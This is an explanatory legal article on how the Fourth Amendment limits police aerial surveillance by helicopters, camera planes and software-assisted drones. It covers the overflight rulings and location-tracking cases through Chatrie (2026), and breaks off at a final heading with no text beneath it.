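# Legal limits on AI-enabled persistent aerial surveillance by police

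## Police aircraft, and when watching counts as a search

Police aerial surveillance is the use of helicopters, planes and drones to watch people and places from above. Los Angeles has flown police helicopters since the 1950s, and for most of that time an officer had to watch from the aircraft, so the surveillance ended when the flight did. Recording cameras, cheap drones and software that picks people and vehicles out of video have changed that. Surveillance is persistent when police watch a person or an area continuously, or often enough to reconstruct movements.

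The Fourth Amendment is the main constitutional limit on police aerial surveillance in the United States, and judges developed most of its rules with human observers and brief surveillance in mind. Whether those rules can also limit automated tracking depends on the facts of each case: whom police watched, over what area and for how long, what data they kept, and how they identified the person in the images.

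### Helicopters, camera planes and drones

Crewed aircraft are the oldest tool and the most expensive. Los Angeles, which has an unusually busy fleet, usually keeps two helicopters in the air 20 hours a day. The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit of the Los Angeles Police Department's Air Support Division* (2023) put the cost at $2,916 per flight hour, though a police official called its fuel figures "inflated" in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD slams highly inaccurate audit that questioned millions spent on helicopters* (2024). A helicopter can stay over a scene for more than two hours, and its crew can look closely, but only at one car chase or one backyard at a time. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Review of Air Support Division's Deployment Model* (2025) also describes special flights that track robbery and burglary suspects from high altitude. Those flights took 618 hours in the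 first part of 2025 and led to 47 arrests, or about 13 flight hours per arrest. At that hourly cost, no department follows many people, so for decades expense partly restricted aerial surveillance as a law might have.

A wide-area camera plane circles high over a city with an array of cameras and photographs a whole district, or most of the city, about once a second for hours. The images cover so much ground that a person appears as a dot, with no visible face, and license plates are unreadable. Analysts follow a dot from image to image to see where it came from and where it went, and they identify the person from another source, such as an address or a street camera. Since the images include everyone in view, police can wait until after a crime to choose whom to follow, which is called retrospective tracking. Baltimore's police ran the best-known American program of this kind.

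Small drones capture far more detail but stay up for much less time. The Los Angeles Police Department estimates that the leading police models fly for about 40 minutes, which leaves 15 to 25 minutes at the scene. AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log*, which gathers the flight records that 182 agencies chose to publish up to September 2026, lists 294,652 flights averaging about 16 minutes. Drones are also much cheaper than helicopters. In 2018 a common model with a powerful zoom camera cost about $6,000, while a helicopter cost $500,000 to $3 million, according to *These Police Drones are Watching You*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Some 1,500 police and sheriff's departments flew drones by late 2024, 150% more than in 2018, according to Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025).

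Police drones vary in what they carry. *Drones and Robots*, a guide by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists thermal cameras, license plate readers and even equipment for intercepting phone calls. Ordinary practice may be simpler. In Tennessee, MTAS (2026), the state university's advisory service for cities, found that most public-safety drones had cameras and thermal imaging but that very few agencies had linked them to other police technology. Drones' short battery life is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a department can send a second drone as the first returns, power one through a wire from the ground, or fly over the same block every day.

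### Capturing, keeping, looking up, analyzing

A police flight can involve four separate acts: capturing images, keeping them, looking something up in them, and analyzing them with software. Suppose a drone films a traffic crash during a 20-minute flight, and the officer watching the screen sees only the crash. If the department keeps the video for a year, a detective can later check whether a certain car was outside the clinic at the edge of the frame. Software can also read every legible plate in that video, and in the video from every other flight, and list cars that nobody had asked about. Neither use requires another flight. EFF reports that police can store, share and analyze drone footage like any other video, and that feeding it into a plate-reader network takes very little extra software.

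Scholars often divide this sequence in two. In *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, Slobogin and Brayne (2022) distinguish real-time watching from access to existing records, and note that aerial cameras can be used for either. The distinction is easy to apply when a private company holds the records. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned phone locations that Google had collected and stored, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated the search as occurring when police gained access to them.

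Police who fly their own camera have the images as soon as they are recorded. A court could treat the recording, the later lookup, both or neither as a search. The choice matters in practice because police have no suspect to describe to a judge before a flight over a whole city, but they can usually name a crime, a place and an hour before a lookup.

### The Fourth Amendment and the telephone booth

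The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects." It restrains only the government; other laws govern private companies and neighbors. "Search" is a technical term here for government conduct that the Amendment regulates. When a court decides that police did not search, the Amendment does not limit what they did, so they needed no warrant, suspicion or particular reason. Much of the litigation over aerial surveillance is therefore about whether police conducted a search.

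To decide whether police had conducted a search, courts once looked for a physical intrusion on someone's property. The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning illegal bets from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. He used a certain public telephone booth at about the same time each morning, so they attached a listening and recording device to the outside and switched it on only when he was there. They made six recordings of about three minutes each, and when the device once picked up someone else's words, they did not listen. The appeals court upheld the conviction because no agent or device had entered the booth.

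The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places." It does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, even at home, but it may protect what a person tries to keep private, even in a place open to the public. The government had pointed out that anyone could see Katz through the booth's glass. The Court replied that he had shut the door against "the uninvited ear," not "the intruding eye." That reasoning offers little help to someone under an aerial camera, who objects to being watched rather than overheard.

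Justice John Marshall Harlan, in a separate opinion, stated the rule in the form that courts now use. A person must show an actual expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. Harlan added that people talking in the open could not reasonably expect that nobody would overhear them. A physical intrusion on property to get information still counts as a search, but aircraft seldom intrude physically, so courts decide most aerial cases under the expectation-of-privacy test.

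The *Katz* test has always had opponents. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the Amendment's words describe tangible things, which a conversation is not, and that judges should not update them. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but wanted to abandon *Katz* and return to a test based on property. A more practical worry is that the test might protect people less as surveillance becomes routine. If drones are overhead every day, perhaps nobody can reasonably expect to be free of them. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority in *Chatrie* resisted this reasoning, writing that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could withhold from the government. It is less clear how far this helps a person in plain view from the sky, and Harlan's remark about talking in the open suggests it may not.

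### Warrants, yards and emergencies

In *Katz*, agents had good grounds to suspect one man and monitored him in one phone booth for less than 20 minutes in all. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that they had acted with restraint, but it ruled against the government because the agents had set their own limits, when a judge should have set them in advance. Likewise, a police department's own drone policy cannot replace a judge's order once a court calls a flight a search. Where a flight is not a search, that policy may be the only limit.

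A warrant is a judge's order, and it has two main requirements. Probable cause means a fair probability, based on facts sworn to the judge, that police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. Particularity means that the warrant describes the place, and the people or things police may seize, closely enough that officers do not decide the scope themselves. A warrant to film one suspect's yard on one afternoon could meet both requirements, but it is hard to see how a warrant to photograph a city could, since police suspect almost no one in the picture. A warrant to look up one hour of stored images around a shooting falls somewhere in between. *Chatrie* leaves room for argument about such a warrant, because the justices left it to the appeals court to decide whether a warrant to identify phones near a bank robbery had met both requirements at each of its stages.

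The home gets the strongest protection, and some of that protection extends to the curtilage, the yard and other ground immediately around it. In *United States v. Dunn* (1987), the Supreme Court listed four factors for deciding where curtilage ends: how close the ground is to the house, whether a fence encloses both, what the residents use the ground for, and what they have done to block the view of people passing by. Land farther out is "open field," which the Fourth Amendment does not protect, even from officers who walk onto it. All four factors suit an observer at ground level; a high fence, for example, can block a passer-by's view but not the view from a plane.

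Police may also search without a warrant in an emergency, such as when they are chasing a fleeing suspect, preventing the destruction of evidence, or trying to save a life. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule for saving a life in *Case v. Montana* (2026). Officers had entered William Case's house after his ex-girlfriend reported that he had threatened suicide over the phone and that she had then heard a pop and silence. Through the windows, they had seen an empty holster and what looked like a note. The Court unanimously upheld the entry. It held that officers need an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is badly hurt or about to be. This standard requires more than the suspicion that justifies stopping a person on the street, but it does not have to amount to probable cause. Once inside, officers may search only as far as the emergency requires. *Case* did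 not involve drones, but by the same reasoning an emergency would justify using a drone to look for the injured person and would not by itself justify going through the video a month later for something else.

### Why a violation may bring no remedy

Evidence from an unlawful police search can still be used against a defendant. The usual remedy in a criminal case is the exclusionary rule, which keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of the trial. The good-faith exception allows the evidence when police reasonably relied on legal authority that turned out to be invalid. The Supreme Court created the exception in 1984 for invalid warrants, and extended it to unconstitutional statutes in 1987 and to overturned precedents in 2011. The Court reasoned that exclusion exists to deter police misconduct, and an officer who followed the law as it stood committed none. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found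 that the warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

To see how often this happens, Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, collected the available written rulings from three sample months between 2015 and 2021. Of 1,161 rulings on Fourth Amendment requests to exclude evidence, more than one in eight applied the exception. In nearly 30% of those, the court never decided whether the search had been lawful. The true effect is probably larger, since some defendants will not file a request they expect to lose.

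Tokson and Gentithes argue that the good-faith exception rewards police for adopting a new technology early and citing old precedent for it, because whatever they collect before a court objects will stay in evidence. The argument seems strong for aerial tracking, where the older cases concern officers looking out of aircraft. But the officers in *Davis v. United States* (2011) had followed a binding precedent exactly, and a judge could well decide that a ruling about one flight does not authorize a month of automated tracking. The agents in *Katz* (1967) had also relied on Supreme Court precedents, and the Court refused to excuse them, though today their recordings would probably be admitted.

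Someone whom police never charge has no trial at which to seek the exclusion of evidence, and would have to sue. Qualified immunity protects individual officers from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. The Supreme Court, as quoted by Tokson and Gentithes, has said that it covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law." When a surveillance tool is new, there is seldom an earlier decision similar enough to have clearly established the right. Immunity does not block a suit for a court order to stop the practice. It also does not protect the city, although a city is liable only for its own policies and customs.

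A person who challenges surveillance in court must also have standing, which means being the right person to bring the complaint. A criminal defendant can object only to a violation of their own rights. If a drone films a stolen car in a neighbor's yard, the thief usually cannot rely on the neighbor's privacy. In a civil suit, the plaintiff must show a real injury, past or imminent, which can be impossible when the surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared federal wiretapping lacked standing because they could not show that the government would intercept their own calls. Residents should have less trouble showing injury when police openly photograph their entire city.

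### State law above the federal floor

The Fourth Amendment sets a minimum, and states may protect people further. *Katz* itself left a person's general right to privacy largely to state law. State judges can read their own constitution to cover police conduct that isn't a search under the federal one, or to provide a stronger remedy, though they can later overrule those decisions. In 1988, North Carolina's supreme court read the state constitution to require courts to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, with no exception for good faith. The court overruled that decision in 2025, as Dixon explains in *The Good Faith Exception* (2026).

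Statutes can be more specific than constitutions. A legislature can set the number of days police may keep video, forbid face recognition on it, or bar evidence from an illegal flight regardless of what the officer believed, all without deciding what counts as a "search." According to POGO, Florida, Maine, North Dakota and Virginia had passed some form of warrant requirement for police drones by 2018, but such laws do not cover planes with a pilot on board.

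## The Supreme Court's overflight rulings of the 1980s

Three Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s are still the starting point for deciding what American police may look at from the air without a warrant. Two involved marijuana behind a home, and the third involved a chemical plant. The government won each by one vote. In all three cases, officials already knew which property they wanted to see, so the justices never had to consider software that finds or follows people.

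### A backyard from 1,000 feet

The U.S. Supreme Court case *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) began when an anonymous caller told police in Santa Clara, California, that marijuana was growing in a backyard. A 6-foot outer fence and a 10-foot inner fence blocked the view from the ground, so later that day Officer Shutz chartered a private plane and flew over at 1,000 feet with another officer. Both were trained to recognize marijuana, and with the naked eye they identified plants 8 to 10 feet tall in a 15-by-25-foot plot. They also photographed the area with a standard 35mm camera. A judge issued a warrant based on what Shutz had seen, and police seized 73 plants.

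The Court ruled 5–4 that the flight was not a search. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the yard was curtilage, and that the fence showed a wish for privacy at least from the street. His public-vantage argument ran as follows:

1. The plane was in public navigable airspace, where anyone may fly.
2. From there the officers saw, with the naked eye, only what any passenger who glanced down could have seen.
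3. *Katz* leaves unprotected whatever a person knowingly exposes to the public.
4. Private and commercial flights are routine, so a person cannot reasonably expect that nobody overhead will see an uncovered yard.
5. Looking down from the plane therefore invaded no reasonable expectation of privacy, and police needed no warrant to do it.

California had compared the view from the plane to the view through a knothole in a fence, and Burger compared it to a repair mechanic's view from a utility pole. A state appeals court had distinguished the officers' flight, which was made specifically to look into one yard, from a routine patrol that happened to pass over. Burger rejected that distinction because he could not see why a plane's purpose should change what the person below expects.

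The majority's argument is weakest where it relies on what a hypothetical air passenger could see. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with three others, wrote that passengers get only a "fleeting, anonymous, and nondiscriminating glimpse" of the ground. Powell considered the chance that one of them would notice something private and connect it with a particular person too trivial to guard against, which is why many people build fences but few build roofs over their yards. Powell added that if Shutz had climbed a ladder to look over the fence, the majority would surely have called it an unreasonable search. Burger replied mainly that flights are routine, but that doesn't show that passengers watch the yards below.

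The Court also did not rule on the photograph. The parties had not raised it as a separate issue, and Shutz had testified that it did not show the plants' true color. The Court therefore allowed officers to look into a yard from a plane without deciding whether they may record what they see, keep the images or review them later.

### A chemical plant through a mapping camera

*Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), which the Court decided on the same day as *California v. Ciraolo*, concerned aerial photographs of an industrial site. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to check emissions from power plants inside Dow's 2,000-acre complex in Midland, Michigan. Dow allowed one inspection but refused a second. Instead of seeking a warrant, EPA hired a commercial photographer, who took about 75 color pictures from 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet with a mapping camera mounted on the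 floor of the plane. The camera cost more than $22,000. Under magnification, some of the pictures showed power lines half an inch across.

Dow tried to protect its privacy. It spent at least $3.25 million a year on security, and its staff tracked down the pilots of suspicious flights to find out whether they had taken pictures. But roofing just one of its open-air plants would have cost about $15 million.

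All nine justices agreed that EPA had legal authority to use aerial photography. They split 5–4 on whether it was a search, and Burger again wrote for the majority, holding that it was not. He considered a factory's grounds more like an open field than a yard, because the intimate activities of family life do not take place there. The camera was precise but conventional, and anyone with a plane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures.

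Burger wrote that police might need a warrant to watch private property with "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public," such as satellites. He added that a device that could hear through walls would raise far more serious questions. In a footnote to *Ciraolo*, he had also quoted California's concession that aerial observation could become invasive if technology revealed intimate activities that police and neighbors could not otherwise perceive. These remarks were not binding, but later courts could build on them.

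Powell objected that a limit based on what the public can buy puts privacy at risk "as technological advances become generally disseminated." He also doubted that Burger had applied the limit honestly, since few members of the public were likely to buy a $22,000 camera.

Another part of the ruling could matter a good deal for stored video. The government said that it had not yet enlarged the photographs significantly, and Burger judged them largely in that form. They showed no identifiable faces and no recognizable object as small as a class ring. The Court had never treated a merely potential invasion of privacy as a search. A police department could make the same argument about hours of drone footage that nobody has yet analyzed. That argument is harder to make now because the Court wrote in *Chatrie* (2026) that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds.

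### A greenhouse from 400 feet

Three years later, in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Court considered a lower flight. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had received an anonymous tip about marijuana on a rural property. The owner, Riley, lived there in a mobile home, with a greenhouse 10 to 20 feet behind it. Trees, shrubs and the home hid the greenhouse's open sides from the ground, but about a tenth of the roof was missing. An officer circled twice in a helicopter at 400 feet and saw through the gaps, with the naked eye, what he took to be marijuana.

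In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), five justices voted for the police but disagreed about the reason, so there was no majority opinion. Justice Byron White wrote for four of them, who thought *Ciraolo* decided the case. Aviation rules kept planes above 500 feet, or 1,000 feet over congested areas, but let helicopters fly lower if they endangered nobody, so any member of the public could legally have looked into the greenhouse from a helicopter. White did not say that every legal flight would be constitutional. He noted that the officer had seen no intimate details of home life, and that the helicopter had caused no undue noise, wind, dust or threat of injury.

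Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote but thought that White relied too heavily on aviation rules, which are meant to protect safety, not privacy. She asked whether members of the public fly at that height regularly enough that a resident should expect them. She reasoned that a person can build a fence to block the view from the road but cannot block every view from the air without giving up the use of the yard. Frequent police flights would not settle the question. O'Connor believed that the public made considerable use of the air at 400 feet and above, and she put the burden of proving otherwise on Riley, who had offered no evidence. Below that height, public flights, particularly by helicopters circling over a home, might be rare enough that a resident could reasonably expect privacy from them.

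The four dissenters agreed with O'Connor that a legal altitude is not enough, so that view had five votes even though the police won. She and the dissenters disagreed mostly about how common private helicopter flights at 400 feet were. The constitutional right depended on this, but neither side had measured it. Justice William Brennan, joined by two others, thought such flights were rare except near airports and busy roads. Justice Harry Blackmun suspected the same, and would have made the prosecution prove otherwise for any flight below 1,000 feet.

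Brennan also pointed out that, under White's reasoning, a person's privacy from an officer 400 feet overhead depends on whether the officer is in a plane or a helicopter. He then imagined police using a helicopter that could hover just above a patio without noise, wind or dust to learn what people were reading and who had come to dinner. White's reasoning seemed to allow this as long as aviation rules permitted the flight. Brennan called the imagined helicopter "miraculous," but a small drone with a good camera now comes close to it.

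### Heat from a house

The Court considered enhanced vision again in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), this time from the ground. A federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps in his home in Florence, Oregon. In 1992, agents in a car scanned the building for a few minutes with a thermal imager, which turns infrared radiation into a picture of warmer and cooler surfaces. The scan showed that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

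The Court held 5–4 that the scan was a search. Under the test in Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, police search a home when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by physically intruding, "at least" when the technology "is not in general public use." The scan was a search even though the picture was crude and showed no people, because in a home "all details are intimate details." Scalia traced the public-use condition to *Ciraolo*, where the Court had relied on flights being routine. He wrote that the Court did not need to reexamine the condition because thermal imaging was clearly not routine.

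Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called the condition "somewhat perverse," since the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He doubted that the agents' device met the condition even then, because manufacturers had made thousands of similar imagers and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number.

*Kyllo* is less helpful to someone who objects to prolonged surveillance. In a footnote, Scalia wrote that police might learn how many people are in a house through year-round surveillance, and he contrasted this with breaking in to find out. He seems to have assumed that watching a house from outside for a year would be lawful, although that question was not at issue in the case.

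### The same reasoning applied to a drone

Police might fly a drone with zoom and thermal cameras at 200 feet over a fenced backyard. If the flight breaks aviation rules, even White's reasoning in *Riley* may not justify it, because he wrote that an illegal altitude would have made that a different case. If the flight is legal, the result depends on where the cameras point and what they pick up.

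The public-vantage argument is strongest when the drone briefly films a street or an open field, where an officer on foot could see much the same thing. It is also fairly strong for a quick, unmagnified look at the yard if the court follows White. A court that follows O'Connor should be more doubtful about the same look, because 200 feet is half the height at which she thought the public commonly flew. Some courts have already extended *Ciraolo* and *Riley* to drones, according to EFF (2024).

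A zoom camera is harder to justify because the officers in *Ciraolo* and *Riley* used the naked eye, and no airplane passenger could read a letter on a patio table. Burger accepted magnification in *Dow*, but for a factory, and he stressed that the plant was not next to a private home. In *Kyllo*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had never decided how much enhancement is too much when police look at a home from a public place. A court could rule either way on a zoom lens, but the comparison with a passenger no longer makes sense once the lens shows what only someone standing in the yard could otherwise see.

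Police conduct a search when they point a thermal camera at a roof to learn what is happening inside the home, at least while thermal cameras are not in general public use. The agents in *Kyllo* did this, and it should make no difference if the camera is on a drone. Using the camera to find a person sitting in a dark yard is less certain to be a search, because Scalia limited his test to the interior of the home. A defendant would still have a good argument, because Scalia read the *Ciraolo* footnote, which was about yards, as a warning against revealing things that people could not otherwise perceive, and he wrote that *Kyllo* vindicated that principle.

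Duration is also a problem for the police. The helicopter in *Riley* circled twice, while a series of drones could hover over one yard all afternoon. EFF argues that the noise of planes and helicopters warns the people below, whereas a drone can record them without their knowledge and can get under eaves and between buildings. Under White's reasoning, however, a drone's quietness favors the police, because undue noise was one of the few things that might have counted against the helicopter flight.

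More civilian drones could weaken protection without any change in the law. If hobbyists and delivery companies regularly fly drones 200 feet above houses, a prosecutor can argue under O'Connor's test that residents should expect drones there. Under that test, the defendant has to prove that such flights are rare. Similarly, if thermal cameras become common in households, police can argue that the cameras are in general public use and that *Kyllo* no longer applies.

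Both arguments have decent replies. O'Connor asked where members of the public travel, and nobody travels in a delivery drone. Even a drone with a navigation camera is a poor substitute for an officer studying one yard, and probably a worse one than Powell's airline passenger. For thermal cameras, Scalia's "at least" leaves open whether using even a common device to learn about the inside of a home is a search. The majority in *Chatrie* relied on *Kyllo* without repeating or rejecting the condition about public use. These replies may persuade a lower court, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on them.

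### Whether the rulings are still good law

*Ciraolo*, *Dow* and *Riley* are still good law, and in *Kyllo* both the majority and the dissent treated them as precedent. The majority in *Chatrie* did not discuss them; the *Riley* it cites is a 2014 case about searching phones. Justice Samuel Alito cited *Ciraolo* in a part of his dissent that only Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined, as one of several cases in which the Court had kept *Katz* within limits. He summarized it as holding that *Katz* does not require a warrant for "aerial surveillance." That is much broader than the actual holding, which covered what officers could see with the naked eye from 1,000 feet.

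In 2024 EFF thought it nearly impossible that the current justices would move far from *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, so it looked to the states, where some courts have rejected *Ciraolo* under their own constitutions. *Chatrie* makes EFF's prediction slightly less certain, but the Court can protect records of where people have been without overruling a case about what an officer saw from a plane. Lower courts that want to restrict drones can already do so by limiting the overflight rulings to brief, unaided views of a single property.

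## Location tracking, from the beeper to Chatrie (2026)

The overflight rulings are about looking at one property. The Supreme Court has developed separate rules for tracking a person's movements, beginning with a radio transmitter in 1983 and reaching Google's phone location records in 2026. None of these cases involved an aerial camera, but they offer the best federal argument that police need a warrant to follow people through stored aerial video.

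### A beeper on the highway

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers in Minnesota suspected several men of making illegal drugs. They hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform that one of the men was about to buy, and followed the car that carried it into Wisconsin. They lost the car and the signal, but a helicopter with a receiver found the signal about an hour later near a cabin. All nine justices agreed that the pursuit, which lasted hours rather than days, was not a search.

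Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in where the car goes, because anyone along the way can see it. Three years later, the Court applied much the same reasoning to police observation from aircraft. Leroy Knotts had warned that such a rule would let police watch any citizen around the clock. Rehnquist answered that if police ever adopted "dragnet type" practices, "different constitutional principles" might apply.

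A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a home was a search because it could show whether a thing or a person was there at a particular time. For almost 30 years, the law on electronic tracking depended mostly on whether the tracked object was indoors.

### Four weeks of GPS and the mosaic idea

*United States v. Jones* (2012) tested that approach with a much better device. Police in Washington, D.C., suspected Antoine Jones of dealing drugs, attached a GPS tracker to the car he drove, and recorded its movements for 28 days. Their warrant had expired before they installed the tracker. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but they gave two different reasons.

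Five justices relied on the physical intrusion, because police had attached a device to private property. Five justices also thought that tracking someone for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was in both groups. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and the other three in the privacy group, noted that before computers, following a suspect for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip they made.

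Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's summary, compares each piece of data to a tile that reveals little until someone sees the whole picture. A car outside a clinic one afternoon could be there for many reasons. If it is there every Tuesday for a month, and outside a pharmacy an hour later, an observer can make a good guess about the driver's health, even though every sighting took place in public.

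The mosaic theory explains how a record of public movements can be private, which is hard to explain under *Katz* alone. It is much less useful to an officer deciding when to get a warrant, because nothing distinguishes the hour when tracking starts to require one from the hour before. Alito concluded that four weeks was too long but did not say where the limit was.

### Seven days of phone records

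In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this reasoning to records that companies already kept. When a phone connects to a cell tower, the carrier logs the time and the tower. Police investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and obtained his records without a warrant. One carrier turned over 127 days of data, and police had ordered another to provide seven. The records located him about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

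The Court held 5–4 that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days or more of such records. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements." He reasoned that people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Police could also get the records cheaply, and because carriers kept them for everyone, officers could look up a person's movements from before that person became a suspect.

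Roberts also declined to apply the third-party doctrine to cell-tower records. Under that doctrine, which the Court created in the 1970s for bank records and dialed phone numbers, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. Cell-tower records reveal far more than bank records or dialed numbers, and people can hardly avoid creating them if they use a phone.

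Chief Justice Roberts described the *Carpenter* ruling as narrow. It left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of location data without a warrant, and it did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras. Police departments that use aerial cameras will want to cite the remark about security cameras. The ruling did not help Carpenter himself, who later lost under the good-faith exception, as Michael Dreeben, who argued the case for the government, notes in Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*.

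### The phones near a credit union

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. The case began in May 2019, when a gunman took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot. Security cameras had recorded him approaching from behind a church, apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him.

They turned to Google's Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It combined Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, GPS and cell-tower signals to record a phone's location about every two minutes, whether or not anyone was using the phone. It was accurate to about 20 meters and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were inside a certain area at a certain time. It had three steps:

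1. Google gave police the locations of all phones within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery, without names. There were 19 users.
2. Police chose nine of the 19, and Google provided two hours of locations for each, now including places outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google provided their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

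The warrant contained almost no criteria for choosing whom to investigate further. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a concurrence that Sotomayor joined, wrote that officers had first asked for the additional data and the identities of all 19 users, and had narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. For three of the nine, the two hours of data showed trips to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

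The Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six and treated the case as a stronger version of *Carpenter*. Location History recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and was far more precise. Police could also start with a place instead of a suspect, which meant that people at a protest march or in a private home had in effect been under surveillance all along.

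The government argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data, because Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan replied that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their locations. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so a rule based on opting in would leave very little protected.

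### No grace period

The government mainly argued that two hours of data was too little to be a search. *Carpenter* had left that question open, and *Knotts* had allowed officers to track a car for hours. Kagan rejected what she called a "grace period," and her reasons are important for applying the case to a 20-minute flight.

Even a short record can reveal a trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer, which a person may want to keep private. Police can use two hours of data to find out who attended a gun show or a political rally. Kagan also denied that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far." The recordings in *Katz* were a search even though they came to only 18 minutes, and an officer who opens a front door just far enough to see a rug has searched the house.

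Kagan then considered the database. Police had looked at two hours of data, but they had chosen those hours with hindsight from a record of everywhere the phone had been. Being able to choose made the short record more useful to them without making the intrusion smaller. She worried that the government could reach all of a person's movements, in public and in private, and called this a "virtual panopticon," after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards can watch any inmate at any time.

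A grace period would also be hard to administer. If the limit were six hours, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would federal and state investigations of the same crime get six hours each?

Stevens & Lee suggest that *Chatrie* may mark the practical end of the mosaic theory, since a court no longer has to aggregate long-term data if two hours are enough to count as a search. That is true for police who want phone data. But Kagan still relied on a mosaic, the complete record in Google's database. She counted what police could have looked at, whereas *Jones* and *Carpenter* had emphasized what they actually obtained. For aerial surveillance, this shifts the focus from the length of a flight to the size of the archive.

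*Chatrie* did not overrule *Knotts*. Kagan gave two reasons why the earlier case did not help the government. First, the beeper was a crude device that helped officers follow a car, and the Court had said at the time that more sweeping surveillance might be different. Second, the officers in *Knotts* tracked the car only on public roads, where it was in plain view, while Location History also tracks people inside buildings. The circle around the credit union included the church next door, and the second batch of data was not limited to the circle.

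### Property, dissent and the questions sent back

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had conducted a search but would have reached that result through property law. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects," which in the 18th century meant personal belongings, and Gorsuch considered Chatrie's Location History an effect. Google's terms called it "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treated computer data as property. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet, so police searched Chatrie's effects when they made Google look through them.

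Gorsuch also asked why following Chatrie digitally for two hours invades his privacy when an officer could tail him for just as long without a warrant. Kagan's answer depends on the database and the places phones go, so it does not automatically apply to other tools. Gorsuch's own theory also has gaps. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) argues that applying property law rigorously would probably leave web browsing records, medical data and biometric data unprotected.

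Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He thought *Carpenter* did not cover the case because police had obtained two hours of data instead of weeks, the circle centered on a credit union, which is a public place, and Chatrie had himself turned on the service. He complained that the majority had issued an advisory opinion, because the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep the evidence admissible. He also argued that the case had not been worth taking, because Google had moved Location History onto users' own phones in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. Barrett wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

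Alito is probably right about Chatrie's own prospects. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also predicts that the good-faith exception will apply, but notes that many other apps still collect users' locations, so the ruling will matter to police who seek data from those companies.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie argues that the first step was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid, because Google had to check all its users to find the 19 inside the circle. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional for a similar reason. Chatrie also argues that the later steps let police make choices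 that belonged to a judge, and Jackson and Sotomayor agreed with that argument. The other justices in the majority took no position, and noted that police may still act without a warrant in an emergency.

### Whether Chatrie reaches aerial video

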